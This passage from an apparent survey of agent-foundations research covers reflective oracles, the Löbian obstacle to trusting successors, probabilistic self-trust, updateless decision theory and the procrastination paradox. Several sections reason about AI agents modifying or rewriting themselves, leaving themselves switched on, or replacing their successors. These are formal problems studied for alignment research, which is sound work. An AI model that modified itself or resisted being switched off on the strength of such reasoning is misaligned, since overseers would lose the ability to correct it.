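The test program outputs 1 with probability above 0.5 exactly when heads is better. The player asks the oracle whether the probability is above 0.5, then plays heads if the answer is yes and tails if it is no. The test program can safely run the other player's program because that program only consults the oracle and stops.

Let x be the chance that player 1 plays heads, and y the chance that player 2 does. Player 1 expects to win y dollars with heads and 1 − y with tails, so player 1's test program outputs 1 with probability y. Player 2 expects 1 − x with heads and x with tails, so player 2's test program outputs 1 with probability 1 − x.

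- If x is above 0.5, the oracle must answer tails to player 2, so y = 0. It must then answer tails to player 1, so x = 0.
- If x is below 0.5, the oracle must answer heads to player 2, so y = 1. It must then answer heads to player 1, so x = 1.
- So x = 0.5. If y were anything but 0.5, the oracle would have to give player 1 a definite answer, so y = 0.5 too.

This is the game's only Nash equilibrium. Neither program tosses a coin, and all the randomness comes from how the oracle breaks ties. The chances can be uneven. If a match on tails pays player 1 only 50 cents, player 2 must play heads a third of the time, because player 1's options are tied only at that frequency.

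In any finite game between players of this kind, their strategies form a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle's answers to their questions satisfy the rules. Every equilibrium also arises from some reflective oracle. This confirms for oracles what a commenter on the 2013 paper had expected of reflective P. The connection also gives another way to build parts of an oracle. For any finite set of questions about programs that ask only those questions, and only a limited number of times, there is a game whose equilibria give the answers. A three-player game is enough for the liar program's one question.

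But the equilibrium the players reach depends on which reflective oracle they use. If both players win whenever their choices match, there are three equilibria: both play heads, both play tails, or both choose at random with even chances. The rules don't favour any of them, even though the third is worse for both players. Some oracles let an endless chain of agents each leave a task to the next. If one player had an oracle for "both play heads" and the other had one for "both play tails", each would wrongly expect a match. Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption that all players use the same oracle critical, and find it hard to justify. They suggest that it might suit members of a common culture, or the parts of a single mind.

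### Learning to predict others and oneself

Real players rarely have each other's source code, so they must learn from each other's actions. In 1993, Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer showed that players who know the game and update their beliefs by conditionalization come close to a Nash equilibrium if each gives positive probability to the others' actual strategies from the start. This condition, called a *grain of truth*, is hard to meet because finding the best response to a large class of strategies usually takes a more powerful program than any in the class.

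Programs with a reflective oracle avoid this problem, since the best response to a mixture of such programs is again such a program. Leike and colleagues used this to obtain a class that includes every computable strategy. They also showed that if the players don't know the game, a grain of truth is not enough to ensure that they approach an equilibrium. In one repeated game of Matching Pennies, player 2 always plays heads, while player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails and wins two thirds of the time. Each would do better by changing strategy, but neither ever tries, because both began almost certain that any deviation would lead to permanent ruin. Players do approach an equilibrium if they explore by *Thompson sampling*, which means they pick a hypothesis at random according to its current probability and act on it for a while.

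In 2025, Wyeth and colleagues, two of whom had also worked on the 2016 paper, wrote that the earlier paper did not quite state or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, and they supplied one. They extended the limit-computable oracle from programs that output 0 or 1 to programs with any finite set of outputs. They also applied the oracle to Self-AIXI, an idealised agent that predicts its own future actions instead of planning them, and chooses the action with the best predicted results. Earlier work on Self-AIXI assumed that the agent's strategy was among those it considered possible, but did not construct a class of strategies for which this holds. Strategies that use a reflective oracle form such a class. Sharing an oracle is also less of a worry here, because a single agent can reasonably use one oracle for its beliefs about both itself and its environment.

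In *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) extend self-prediction to agents with beliefs about whole "universes" that include the agents themselves. They object that a reflective oracle influences an agent's predictions arbitrarily when it fills in numbers for programs that never stop. They therefore define an oracle that answers questions only about the agent's overall prediction, which is a weighted mixture over all programs of a certain kind. This oracle can also answer either way on ties, and they prove that it exists. However, each program must fix in advance how often it will consult the oracle before its next output, and the agents can plan only a limited number of steps ahead. The new oracle is also specific to one set of initial beliefs, whereas agents with different initial beliefs can share a reflective oracle.

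The two kinds of agent also treat their own choices differently. In the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, an agent built by Fallenstein and colleagues defects because it compares its actions while holding the copy's behaviour fixed, and mutual defection is the only equilibrium. The agents built by Meulemans and colleagues treat their own choice as evidence of what the copy will do, which favours cooperation. Accurate self-prediction is compatible with both outcomes, so whether the copies cooperate depends on the decision rule.

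All these results assume that the true environment is one the agent considered possible. Kusum studies a predictor that does not need to model its whole environment. Suppose every even-numbered bit of a sequence repeats the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits follow no computable pattern. Kusum proves that the best predictor in the class of programs with a reflective oracle still learns the rule for the even bits. The proof compares this predictor with a second one that follows the rule on even bits and copies the first predictor's forecasts on odd bits. Because the class includes the second predictor, its total advantage over the first is bounded.

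Similar reasoning shows that the predictor is calibrated on every sequence, even one constructed to contradict its forecasts. Suppose each bit is 0 if the predictor gives 1 a probability above 0.5, and 1 otherwise. If the predictor gave 1 a probability above 0.6 infinitely often, those forecasts would be badly calibrated, because each would be followed by a 0. The same argument works for any other margin above or below 0.5, so the forecasts must approach 0.5, the liar program's probability. Kusum's theorem tests calibration over a range of forecasts, giving gradually less weight to those near the edge of the range. With a sharp cutoff at 0.5, the theorem would fail on this sequence, because every forecast above 0.5 is followed by a 0, however close to 0.5 it is.

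## Can an agent trust a successor whose reasoning it cannot check step by step?

Agents that share a reflective oracle can predict each other, but an agent that builds a successor may be unable to predict it, because the successor may think faster and see more than its builder. *Vingean Reflection* (Fallenstein and Soares, 2015) discusses how an agent can reason reliably about future versions of itself that are far more intelligent than it is. The title refers to the novelist Vernor Vinge, who argued that authors cannot predict what characters much cleverer than themselves would do.

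Chess suggests that an agent could trust a successor without being able to check each step of its reasoning. You can't predict every move of a much stronger player, because if you could, you would be just as strong yourself. But you can be confident that the player will beat you, because you know the moves are chosen to win.

### An agent that acts only on proofs

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff studied the problem in a 2013 draft, announced in *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*. Their agents approve building very similar agents, which do the same in turn, so the design repeats like a pattern of tiles.

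Suppose an agent runs a chemical plant and takes an action only after proving, in some theory T, that the action is safe. It considers handing over to a faster program that follows the same rule. Handing over is itself an action, so the agent first has to prove that it is safe:

1. The agent reads the successor's code and proves that the successor will take an action b only after proving in T that b is safe.
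2. So if the successor takes action b, then T proves "b is safe".
3. If T proves "b is safe", then b is safe.
4. So whatever the successor does is safe.

The agent needs step 3 for every b, because it doesn't know which actions the successor will think of. For example, T proves that opening all the valves at once is unsafe. If T also proved step 3 for this action, then by Löb's theorem it would prove the action safe, and T would be inconsistent. The agent can prove step 3 only for actions that T already proves safe, and it has no list of those.

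This is the Löbian obstacle, and it arises even when the successor is no smarter than the agent. The agent cannot approve an exact copy of itself, or even justify leaving itself switched on, because its future self is also a successor.

*Working through a small tiling result* describes the same obstacle using an example in which a program is good if it takes a piece of chocolate and allows only good successors. If the theory proved that every provably good program is good, that would apply even to a program that refuses the chocolate, and by Löb's theorem the theory would then prove that this program is good. The post suggests that the obstacle probably arises because a proof of fixed length would have to guarantee the correctness of later proofs of any length.

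The agent can prove step 3 if its successor uses a weaker theory. Let T₀ be Peano arithmetic, and let T₁ add the claim that whatever T₀ proves is true, T₂ the same claim about T₁, and so on. An agent that uses T₃ can approve a successor that uses T₂, which can approve one that uses T₁, which can approve one that uses T₀. That last agent can approve only successors that use theories weaker than Peano arithmetic. Starting at a higher level only delays this. An agent that accepts all the levels at once can choose a successor that uses a million of them, but it has to choose some finite number, and each later successor must use fewer.

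One commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* thought that this loss hardly mattered, because science needs only a small part of the mathematics in ZFC. The reply was that each successor's theory is weaker than the last, whatever theory the first agent uses. Another commenter expected successors to improve their search for proofs but keep the theory that checks them. However, the agent cannot approve a successor that keeps the same theory.

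### Do real systems face the obstacle?

In a discussion of MIRI's research in November 2013, a researcher who worked on machine learning and program verification called the obstacle a misguided problem and gave two counterexamples. People predict their own behaviour fairly well without having solved anything like it. Verification tools also routinely prove facts about programs, although no method can settle such questions for every program. They can do this because they are allowed to return "unsure". An agent that gets this result for a proposed change to its code can propose a different change.

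The critic also sketched how an agent might check a change. The agent could divide the possible states of the world into finitely many groups, draw an arrow from one group to another wherever a move might be possible, and check the resulting diagram. A computer can always finish this check, and the agent can choose changes that are easy to check.

Christiano agreed that MIRI's director had overstated the significance of his result. But he thought there was still something to understand, since no formal framework captured how someone can reason that their decisions are good because their beliefs match reality.

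A logician who worked on the obstacle with MIRI gave a longer reply. Suppose each AI in a series builds the next. Nobody can examine the millionth in detail, because its builder will use design principles that nobody yet understands. We can only argue in general terms that the first AI builds only safe successors, which build only safe successors, and so on. The first AI also needs this argument, but Löb's theorem prevents the AI from using it.

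The logician also pointed out that the critic relied on the same argument. The critic had suggested that an AI could be safe if it accepted only changes that came with a proof of safety. Anyone reassured by this believes that a change is safe if there is a proof that it is, which is step 3.

Another participant had written a tool that checks whether compiled code mixes up different types of data. He said he had worked out the structure of the proof himself and the tool only filled in the details. In his view, Löb's theorem is not an obstacle for such tools because they are not general reasoners and never assert their own soundness.

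The logician accepted that ordinary human reasoning doesn't run into the obstacle, but doubted that it was reliable enough. A mind that improved itself through a billion small changes would have to be extraordinarily sure of each one. If each had a one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals, it should expect about a thousand corruptions. Formal proof was the only way the logician knew to reach that confidence. The critic expected that some way of reasoning closer to human reasoning would still be safe enough, and agreed that this was probably their main disagreement.

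The critic was right that nobody had identified a concrete system that the obstacle stopped. The logician had only simplified models, since nobody in 2013 could write down a general AI that acted in the real world. But the verification tools do not resolve the logician's question, because they show that a program meets a specification that somebody can write in advance, while the builder of a cleverer successor has to rely on conclusions that nobody has reached yet.

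Many useful changes don't require this kind of reliance. A third participant imagined an AI that bakes cakes in a box with a red button that kills a puppy. A safety module vetoes any plan that might press the button. If the AI wants to replace a sorting method in its code with a faster one, the module can approve the change because it can prove that both methods always give the same result, so the new program will choose the same plans as the old one. The module could approve a billion such changes without proving its own soundness. But this standard rules out any successor that reaches a conclusion its builder would not have reached.

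A reader of the 2013 draft asked why people should work on the problem at all, since an AI that cares about its goals would refuse to modify itself until it had solved the problem, just as Gandhi would refuse a pill that might change his values. One reply was that actions that change oneself are hard to separate from other actions, since even eating eggs might affect Gandhi's hormones, and so his temper. Christiano's side added that an AI this cautious would do nothing productive, so people would build something else, quite possibly something they understood less well.

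### Replacing proof with probability

Löb's theorem fails for probabilistic belief, so an agent can trust its own judgment about φ without already believing φ. This removes one reason trust was impossible, but it does not show that any agent has such trust. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit the observation to Stuart Armstrong and note that he did not prove a positive result about successors.

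Suppose the agent at the chemical plant satisfies the outer reflection principle. Its successor uses the same probabilities and takes an action b only if P('b is safe') is above 0.99. For any particular action b that the agent can name, there are two cases:

- If P(b is safe) is below 0.99, the agent is certain that P('b is safe') is too. It is therefore certain that the successor will not take b.
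- If P(b is safe) is 0.99 or more, the successor may take b, but the agent thinks b is at most 1% likely to be unsafe.

Either way, the agent assigns a probability of at most 1% to "the successor takes b, and b is unsafe". The proof-based agent could not establish even this much about an action that T proves neither safe nor unsafe.

However, the agent gets this result by predicting the successor. Because the successor has the same P, the agent knows whether it will consider b safe enough, except when P(b is safe) is exactly 0.99. This is therefore not yet Vingean reflection. For actions it has not listed, the agent would need a general law covering every sentence. The inner reflection principle is such a law, but the agent has to give probability 0 to the claim that it is coherent and obeys this law. It may be able to believe the weaker law about averages, but that law allows large errors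 as long as they cancel out.

A logical inductor revises its probabilities each day so that no efficient trader can exploit it without limit. It does better in one respect. By the self-trust theorem in *Logical Induction*, if the inductor supposes that its later probability for a sentence will be high, its present probability for that sentence is roughly as high, with an error that shrinks to zero over time. This holds even when the inductor has no time to work out the later probability today. But the theorem covers only later beliefs of the same inductor. To trust a successor with different code or evidence, the builder would need to know several more things.

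The agent would need some reason to think that its successor reasons well. Even a proof that the successor is a logical inductor might not be enough. Two logical inductors must eventually agree about every theorem, but they can settle on different probabilities for a sentence that the theory leaves open. The agent would also need to believe that the successor's evidence is genuine and that the successor will respond to it properly. Briggs had to add similar conditions to van Fraassen's reflection principle to deal with the example of the drug LSQ.

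Without a proof, the builder could judge the successor by its record. An inductor that repeatedly sees another program's forecasts, and later learns the answers, should come to rely on forecasts that are better than its own. But Demski and colleagues point out that an agent cannot learn from experience whether a permanent change to itself was good, because it will not have seen all the consequences at any finite time.

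### How small errors add up

Suppose each agent in a chain can rely on the next only to within 0.01, so if the successor gives φ probability p, the builder can count on φ having probability at least p − 0.01. Over two steps, the lower bound falls to p − 0.02. After 100 steps the errors can add up to 1, so even if the last agent is certain of φ, the first can conclude only that φ has probability at least 0. If each step had an independent 1% chance of failure, the whole chain would succeed with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%, but the first agent may have no grounds for assuming independence.

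The total stays small if each error is at most half the one before, because

0.01 + 0.005 + 0.0025 + … = 0.02.

However long the chain, the first agent then loses at most twice the first error. Here are the totals for three patterns:

| Error at step n | Total after 10 steps | Total after 100 steps | Total in an endless chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 | No limit |
| 0.01/n | 0.029 | 0.052 | No limit |
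| Half the one before | 0.01998 | Just under 0.02 | 0.02 |

The middle row matters for logical inductors because the self-trust theorem guarantees that errors shrink to zero but not how quickly. Errors of 0.01/n shrink to zero, yet their sum exceeds 1 after about 10⁴³ steps. That is too many steps to be a practical danger, but errors that shrink more slowly would exceed that total sooner.

Halving the tolerance at each step is demanding, since by the twentieth step the error may be no more than about two in a hundred million. For sentences that the agent can name, the outer reflection principle allows any tolerance above zero, so repeated halving is possible in theory. Unlike the levels of proof strength, tolerances also never run out.

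Physical computers, however, have a minimum error rate. A commenter on *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* asked what would happen if a random physical fault damaged the part of an AI that checks its proofs. If the chance of such damage is the same at every step, the errors follow the first row of the table, no matter how careful the reasoning is. To keep the total below 1% over a billion steps, the chance at each step would have to be under one in a hundred billion.

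### Options that the agent is sure it will reject

In the 2013 example with options A and B, an agent that was certain it would choose B could have absurd beliefs about what would happen if it chose A. Those beliefs made B look better. The same problem can make an agent reject a good successor.

Suppose the agent is certain that it won't build the successor, so "the agent builds it" has probability 0. The outer reflection principle then gives the agent no useful information about what would be true if it did build the successor. The agent may assume that P('φ') would then be badly wrong for many sentences φ, so a successor relying on P would fail. It therefore doesn't build the successor, as it expected. Its distrust doesn't depend on the successor's design, so inspecting the design may not remove the distrust.

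A commenter who had run into this problem considered an agent that "plays chicken", meaning it takes any action it assigns a probability of exactly 0. Such an agent can imagine taking an action it would otherwise reject only by imagining that it assigns that action probability 0, so it has to evaluate the action in a world where its probabilities are wrong about what it is doing.

Trying actions at random would work better. If the agent has even a 1% chance of building the successor, then anything it is certain of remains certain conditional on building the successor, because conditioning on an event with positive probability never changes a probability of 1. This includes everything that the outer principle makes the agent certain of about its own probabilities. However, random experiments that are acceptable in the chocolate example would be hard to justify with a successor that the agent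 cannot switch off.

### When would an agent leave its successor alone?

Demski and colleagues define an agent as trusting a successor if, given the opportunity, the agent would not prefer to modify it. This definition does not depend on whether the successor's beliefs are true. A comment on the 2013 draft illustrates why this matters with a machine that takes all its beliefs from one component. If the component outputs "don't trust this component", the machine still acts on the component's outputs because it has no other source of beliefs, but it will now work to replace itself.

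Some agents fail this test even if they don't doubt anyone's beliefs. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, it asks you for $10. On tails, it pays you $100, but only if you would have paid on heads. Before the toss, the expected value of being someone who pays is 0.5 × $100 − 0.5 × $10 = $45. After you see heads, under most decision theories you should keep your $10. Before the toss, an agent that follows one of these theories would therefore want to change its later self so that it pays.

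Wei Dai's *updateless decision theory* (UDT) avoids this conflict. It picks the response that would have been best to commit to in advance, judged by the agent's original beliefs. In the version called UDT 1.1, the agent chooses a whole policy at once, with a response to every possible observation. Such an agent provably never strictly prefers to modify itself, provided that rewards depend only on its outward behaviour. For any policy that rewires a later choice, another policy makes the same choice without rewiring and earns the same reward.

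Demski and colleagues find this theorem unsatisfying because it involves only one decision, so there is no later decision to trust. They want a result that satisfies what Yudkowsky and Herreshoff called the Vingean principle: an agent should be able to trust another without predicting what it will do.

The earlier version, UDT 1.0, chooses each response separately and may not know what the others will be, so its choices can fail to coordinate. Suppose the agent presses a red or a green button, forgets having done so, and then chooses again, knowing that it is the second time. It wins $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and otherwise nothing. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, though it would rewire that other choice to green if it could. A theorem about UDT 1.0 therefore has to assume that these failures of coordination don't occur.

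For their main theorem, imagine a robot that could solder its own circuits today to force a particular choice tomorrow. The proof has five steps:

1. Soldering is worth exactly as much as pretending to solder and then making the same choice tomorrow anyway. This is a fairness assumption.
2. That is worth no more than the best combination of an ordinary action today and a choice tomorrow.
3. If the robot knows only that tomorrow's choice will belong to the best combination, it expects to do at least as well as if it knew what the choice was.
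4. The robot is certain that the choice that looks best on its own tomorrow also belongs to the best combination.
5. The robot knows that tomorrow it will make the choice that looks best. So some ordinary action today is at least as good as soldering.

This is much closer to Vingean reflection, because the robot relies on knowing how it will choose tomorrow without knowing what it will choose. However, step 3 assumes a great deal. Demski and colleagues compare it to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and consider it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

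The proof also involves the robot's expectations about its own expectations, which brings back self-reference. Demski and colleagues suggest handling this with the 2013 system, but note that it is not computationally feasible. Such an agent would lose little at any one decision by knowing its expectations only to within a margin. If each estimate is off by at most 0.01, the option that looks best is at most 0.02 worse than the actual best option.

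For a more realistic agent, Demski and colleagues would start from logical induction, but it does not fit well with UDT. An updateless agent acts on its original beliefs, and a logical inductor's earliest beliefs can be almost anything because it has done little computation. The agent also needs probabilities for what it will believe later, but a sentence that lists all its beliefs is far longer than any sentence to which it currently assigns a probability. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modified logical inductor that solves this second problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that a theorem like the one about the robot will hold under further conditions, but they have not proved it.

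The theorem about the robot covers only actions that change exactly one later choice and are sure to succeed. According to Demski's *Understanding Trust Project Update* (2026), his 2025 paper *Communication & Trust* drops the separate class of self-modifying actions and gives every action some chance of disrupting the agent's computation. This change fits Gandhi's eggs better, though Demski calls it an incremental improvement.

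*Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax* claims to weaken the assumption behind step 3. If the proof is correct, the robot no longer has to know in advance how good its next move will be. It may misjudge the value of tomorrow's choice, as long as the average size of its errors shrinks to zero as it learns. But the total error can still grow without limit, as it does with the errors of 0.01/n.

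## Can a chain of trusting agents leave the task undone forever?

In an endless sequence of agents, one for each time step, one agent has to press a button, but it doesn't matter which one or when. If each agent trusts the next to see that the job gets done, each has a good reason to leave the button alone, and nobody ever presses it. Yudkowsky called this the procrastination paradox in a 2013 note on work mainly by Herreshoff, Fallenstein, Jacob Hilton and Stuart Armstrong. These agents trust their successors too much, which is the opposite problem to the Löbian obstacle.

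### Agents that act on proofs

Fallenstein and Soares (2014), in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, consider an agent that takes a safe default action unless it finds a proof that an alternative is at least as good. Here the default is to press the button, and the alternative is to wait one step with its code unchanged. The agent reasons that if it waits, it will next either press the button or find a proof that waiting again is just as good. If it trusts that proof, the button gets pressed in both cases, so waiting now is fine. At the next step it is in the same position and reasons the same way.

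The argument requires the agent to accept whatever its later self proves. If both use the same theory, Löb's theorem makes that theory inconsistent, which could explain the bad decision. The paradox also arises when each agent has its own theory. Suppose that a program can list the theories T₁, T₂, T₃, …, and that each includes Peano arithmetic and proves that the next one is sound. Agent n presses the button unless Tₙ proves "some agent after n presses".

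1. Tₙ proves that agent n + 1 either presses or has a proof in Tₙ₊₁ that a still later agent presses.
2. Tₙ also proves that whatever Tₙ₊₁ proves is true. So in both cases, some agent after n presses.
3. Tₙ has now proved "some agent after n presses", so agent n does not press.
4. This holds for every n, so nobody presses, and every theory in the list has proved something false.

The theories can be consistent, but they can't be true of the ordinary numbers. Herreshoff, Fallenstein and Armstrong proved that every theory in any such list has only nonstandard models. Yudkowsky named this result the Procrastination Theorem.

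An agent that uses ZFC at every step fails to justify waiting because of the Löbian obstacle, so it presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares describe the obstacle as what solves the paradox in ZFC, and warn that a solution to the obstacle must not bring the paradox back.

### Agents that share a reflective oracle

Reflective oracles avoid the Löbian obstacle because they use probabilities and may give either answer on exact ties. Suppose each agent receives 1 if it or a later agent presses the button, and 0 otherwise. Let aᵢ be the probability that agent i presses. A program Bᵢ is meant to report whether agent i or any later agent presses, and bᵢ is the probability that it outputs 1.

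Pressing is worth 1 to agent i, and waiting is worth bᵢ₊₁, so the agent asks the oracle whether bᵢ₊₁ is above 1 and presses if the answer is no. If bᵢ₊₁ is below 1, the oracle has to answer no, so the agent presses. If bᵢ₊₁ is exactly 1, the two options tie, and the agent may do anything.

Bᵢ outputs 1 if agent i presses or if Bᵢ₊₁ outputs 1, because it can't check infinitely many agents one by one. Running Bᵢ₊₁ would start an endless chain of programs, so Bᵢ instead uses the oracle to draw a bit that is as likely to be 1 as Bᵢ₊₁'s output. It repeatedly asks the oracle which half of the remaining range contains that probability, and tosses a coin after each answer. The first time the coin lands heads, the bit is set to 1 if the latest answer was the upper half and 0 if it was the lower half. For a probability of 0.7, the chances of drawing a 1 add up to 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/16 + … = 0.7.

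Only one set of values for the bᵢ satisfies the rules:

1. Suppose bᵢ is below 1 for some i.
2. Bᵢ outputs 1 whenever the bit it draws for Bᵢ₊₁ is 1, so bᵢ₊₁ is no larger than bᵢ and is also below 1.
3. Agent i therefore has to press. Then Bᵢ is certain to output 1, so bᵢ = 1, which contradicts step 1.

So bᵢ = 1 for every i. Every agent therefore faces a tie, and the rules don't restrict the aᵢ in a tie. The oracle may answer yes every time, and then nobody presses. The equations still hold, since each bᵢ gets its value of 1 from bᵢ₊₁.

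If nobody presses, the B programs only have to agree on a value, which can be anything from 0 to 1, much as a reflective oracle may give any probability for a program that loops forever. The agents' own rule then excludes every value except 1, even though the true value is 0.

### Agents that use Christiano's logic

MIRI's *New paper* (2014) announced Fallenstein's brief technical report *Procrastination in Probabilistic Logic*. According to Fallenstein and Soares, the report shows that the 2013 system is subject to the paradox in almost the same form as proof-based systems.

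The outer reflection principle and coherence are enough to produce the problem. Suppose all the agents use the same P, and let E(n) be the sentence "some agent at step n or later presses". Agent n presses if and only if P('E(n+1)') < 0.99, so it waits only when it is at least 99% confident that someone after it will press. The diagonal lemma lets us define this self-referential rule.

1. Suppose P(E(n)) is below 0.99 for some n. E(n+1) implies E(n), so P(E(n+1)) is also below 0.99.
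2. By the outer principle, P gives probability 1 to "P('E(n+1)') < 0.99", and so to "agent n presses". Then P(E(n)) = 1, which contradicts step 1.
3. So P(E(n)) is at least 0.99 for every n, and no agent ever presses.

The proof resembles the one for oracles, but E(n) differs from Bᵢ. A program that has to stop can't check every later step, so Bᵢ only returns what Bᵢ₊₁ would output. A sentence can refer to "some step", so E(n) is the false statement that someone presses.

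Some assignments that satisfy the outer principle give probability 1 to every E(n) and also to "agent 1 does not press", "agent 2 does not press" and so on for every agent that one can name. These beliefs are consistent only because P allows for infinite numbers, which lets the agents believe that someone will press the button after infinitely many steps.

The suggestion under *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* to add a small tolerance to the inner reflection principle came from an attempt to block Fallenstein's proof. The tolerance was meant to stop the agent from showing that an eventual press was probable enough. Changing the inner principle would not help the agents above, because the argument about them does not use it.

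### The missing base case

Each step in the agents' reasoning is fine on its own. Someone presses the button at step 1 or later if someone presses it at step 2 or later, which is true if someone presses it at step 3 or later, and so on. But the agents never establish that any particular one of them presses it.

Definitions that refer back to themselves have the same weakness. The factorial function satisfies n! = n × (n − 1)!, but so does the function that is always 0. The base case, 0! = 1, is needed to rule out the second function. A reader of the oracle argument diagnosed the paradox this way and noted that it needs an endless chain of successors. If the relation between an agent and its successor is *well-founded*, meaning that every chain of successors stops somewhere, some agent eventually presses the button.

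The agents cannot tell from the consistency of their beliefs whether the button will ever be pressed. A contradiction can involve only finitely many agents, and the beliefs of any finite group about the button are consistent. For example, the first million agents' beliefs about the button would all be true if agent 1,000,001 pressed it.

### Supplying an end to the chain

The simplest repair is a countdown, in which each agent hands over to one with a weaker theory. In Fallenstein and Soares's example, the theories run from T₇ down to T₀, which allows seven rewrites. The agent with T₀ can't justify another rewrite, so it presses the button at the eighth step if nobody has already done so. The countdown limits the number of rewrites, and the agents can still put the task off until it ends.

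A known final step has the same effect without weakening anyone's theory. The last agent has to press, and since the others know this, they can all wait. But the task then depends on that one agent, so nobody presses if it breaks down or if the end comes a step earlier than expected.

Discounting removes the reason to wait. Suppose that a press is worth 10% less for each step of delay. Pressing now is worth 1, and even if the agent is certain that its successor will press, waiting is worth only 0.9. So the first agent presses at once. This works as long as waiting doesn't improve the reward too quickly:

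| Growth in the reward per step | Press now | After 1 step | After 2 steps | After 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.90 | 0.81 | 0.35 |
| 5% | 1 | 0.945 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| 20% | 1 | 1.08 | 1.17 | 2.16 |

In the bottom row, growth outpaces the discount, so the agent always does better by waiting another step. This puzzle differs from Yudkowsky's paradox, though the two often share a name. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) describes an agent with a reservoir of utility that doubles at every step but needs a fixed amount of upkeep. If the agent believes it has infinitely many steps, it maintains the reservoir forever and never uses it. The agent may be right about what its successors will do, but it has no best time to stop, whereas in Yudkowsky's paradox any time would do.

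Fallenstein suggested a more general condition than discounting, that utility be a *continuous* function of the actions, so that sufficiently late actions can change it only slightly. The original button problem violates this condition because a press is worth 1 however late it comes, while never pressing is worth 0. One might hope to prove that agents with a reflective oracle do well whenever the condition holds.

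For agents that rely on proofs, a result of this kind already exists. Fallenstein and Soares cite Fallenstein's construction of an infinite list of theories that prove only truths, in which each theory trusts the next about a restricted class of statements. The class consists of statements that some checkable condition holds at every time t, for instance that the AI has not destroyed the world by time t. If such a statement is false, it fails at some definite time. "Someone eventually presses the button" is not in this class, because no finite wait can refute it.

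Discounting brings comparisons between plans into the class. Plan A is at least as good as plan B if, at every time, A's reward so far plus the most it could still add is at least B's accumulated reward by any time. The most A could still add shrinks towards zero, so if A is worse, a finite calculation will show this. With computable rewards and discounts, these agents can justify an endless series of rewrites without proving anything false.

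The drawback is that the agent hardly cares about the distant future. At a discount of 10% per step, everything after the hundredth step carries about one part in 38,000 of the total weight. A researcher who worked on the oracle version doubted that we want this, and asked whether there is any length of time after which a wonderful civilization could end and that would be almost as good as if it continued indefinitely. A smaller discount only delays the point after which the future hardly matters.

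### Pressing at random

If every agent presses with a probability of at least 1%, whatever it has concluded, the chance that nobody has pressed falls below 1% after 459 steps and keeps falling towards zero. With a reflective oracle, the bᵢ are still all 1, but they are now correct because some agent eventually presses with probability 1.

The chance of pressing must not shrink too quickly from one agent to the next. If the first agent presses with probability 1/4, the next with probability 1/8, and so on, there is about a 58% chance that nobody ever does.

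Agents can get this randomness by choosing better options more often, but never with certainty. In one researcher's forum proposal, the odds of an action grow exponentially with its expected value. An agent that thinks waiting is exactly as good as pressing would press half the time, so the button would remain unpressed after 20 steps about once in a million tries.

The same agent will sometimes take actions it knows are bad. Suppose an action is worth 0, the alternative is worth 1, and the agent chooses the alternative with odds of e¹⁰ to 1, or about 22,000 to 1. In a million such choices, it will take the bad action about 45 times. That is tolerable if the action only wastes a step, but not if it opens the valves at a chemical plant.

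### Does it matter if time is finite?

Several readers found the paradox hard to take seriously. No real series of agents is infinite, and so many ways of reasoning fail on infinite decision problems that it may be unreasonable to demand correct answers to them. One reader asked for a finite, real-life case in which this kind of procrastination leads to bad actions.

The usual reply is that a person can see that nobody will press the button if everyone follows this rule. If a formal system can't derive this, it has failed to capture some part of good reasoning, and we should be less confident in its other conclusions. A person would probably notice that all the agents are alike, so if one has a good argument for waiting, they all do. An agent that treated its choice as settling what its identical successors do would compare "everyone presses", worth 1, with "everyone waits", worth 0, and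 press. This reasoning helps less when each successor has a new design.

The problem can arise even for agents that run for a finite time, because they only have to believe that there will always be another step. Suppose a machine believes this and follows the rule, but its power fails after a million steps. It postpones the task at every step for the same reason, so the task is still undone when it stops. The same would happen if the machine correctly believed that its power must fail someday, but was certain at every step that at least one more was coming.
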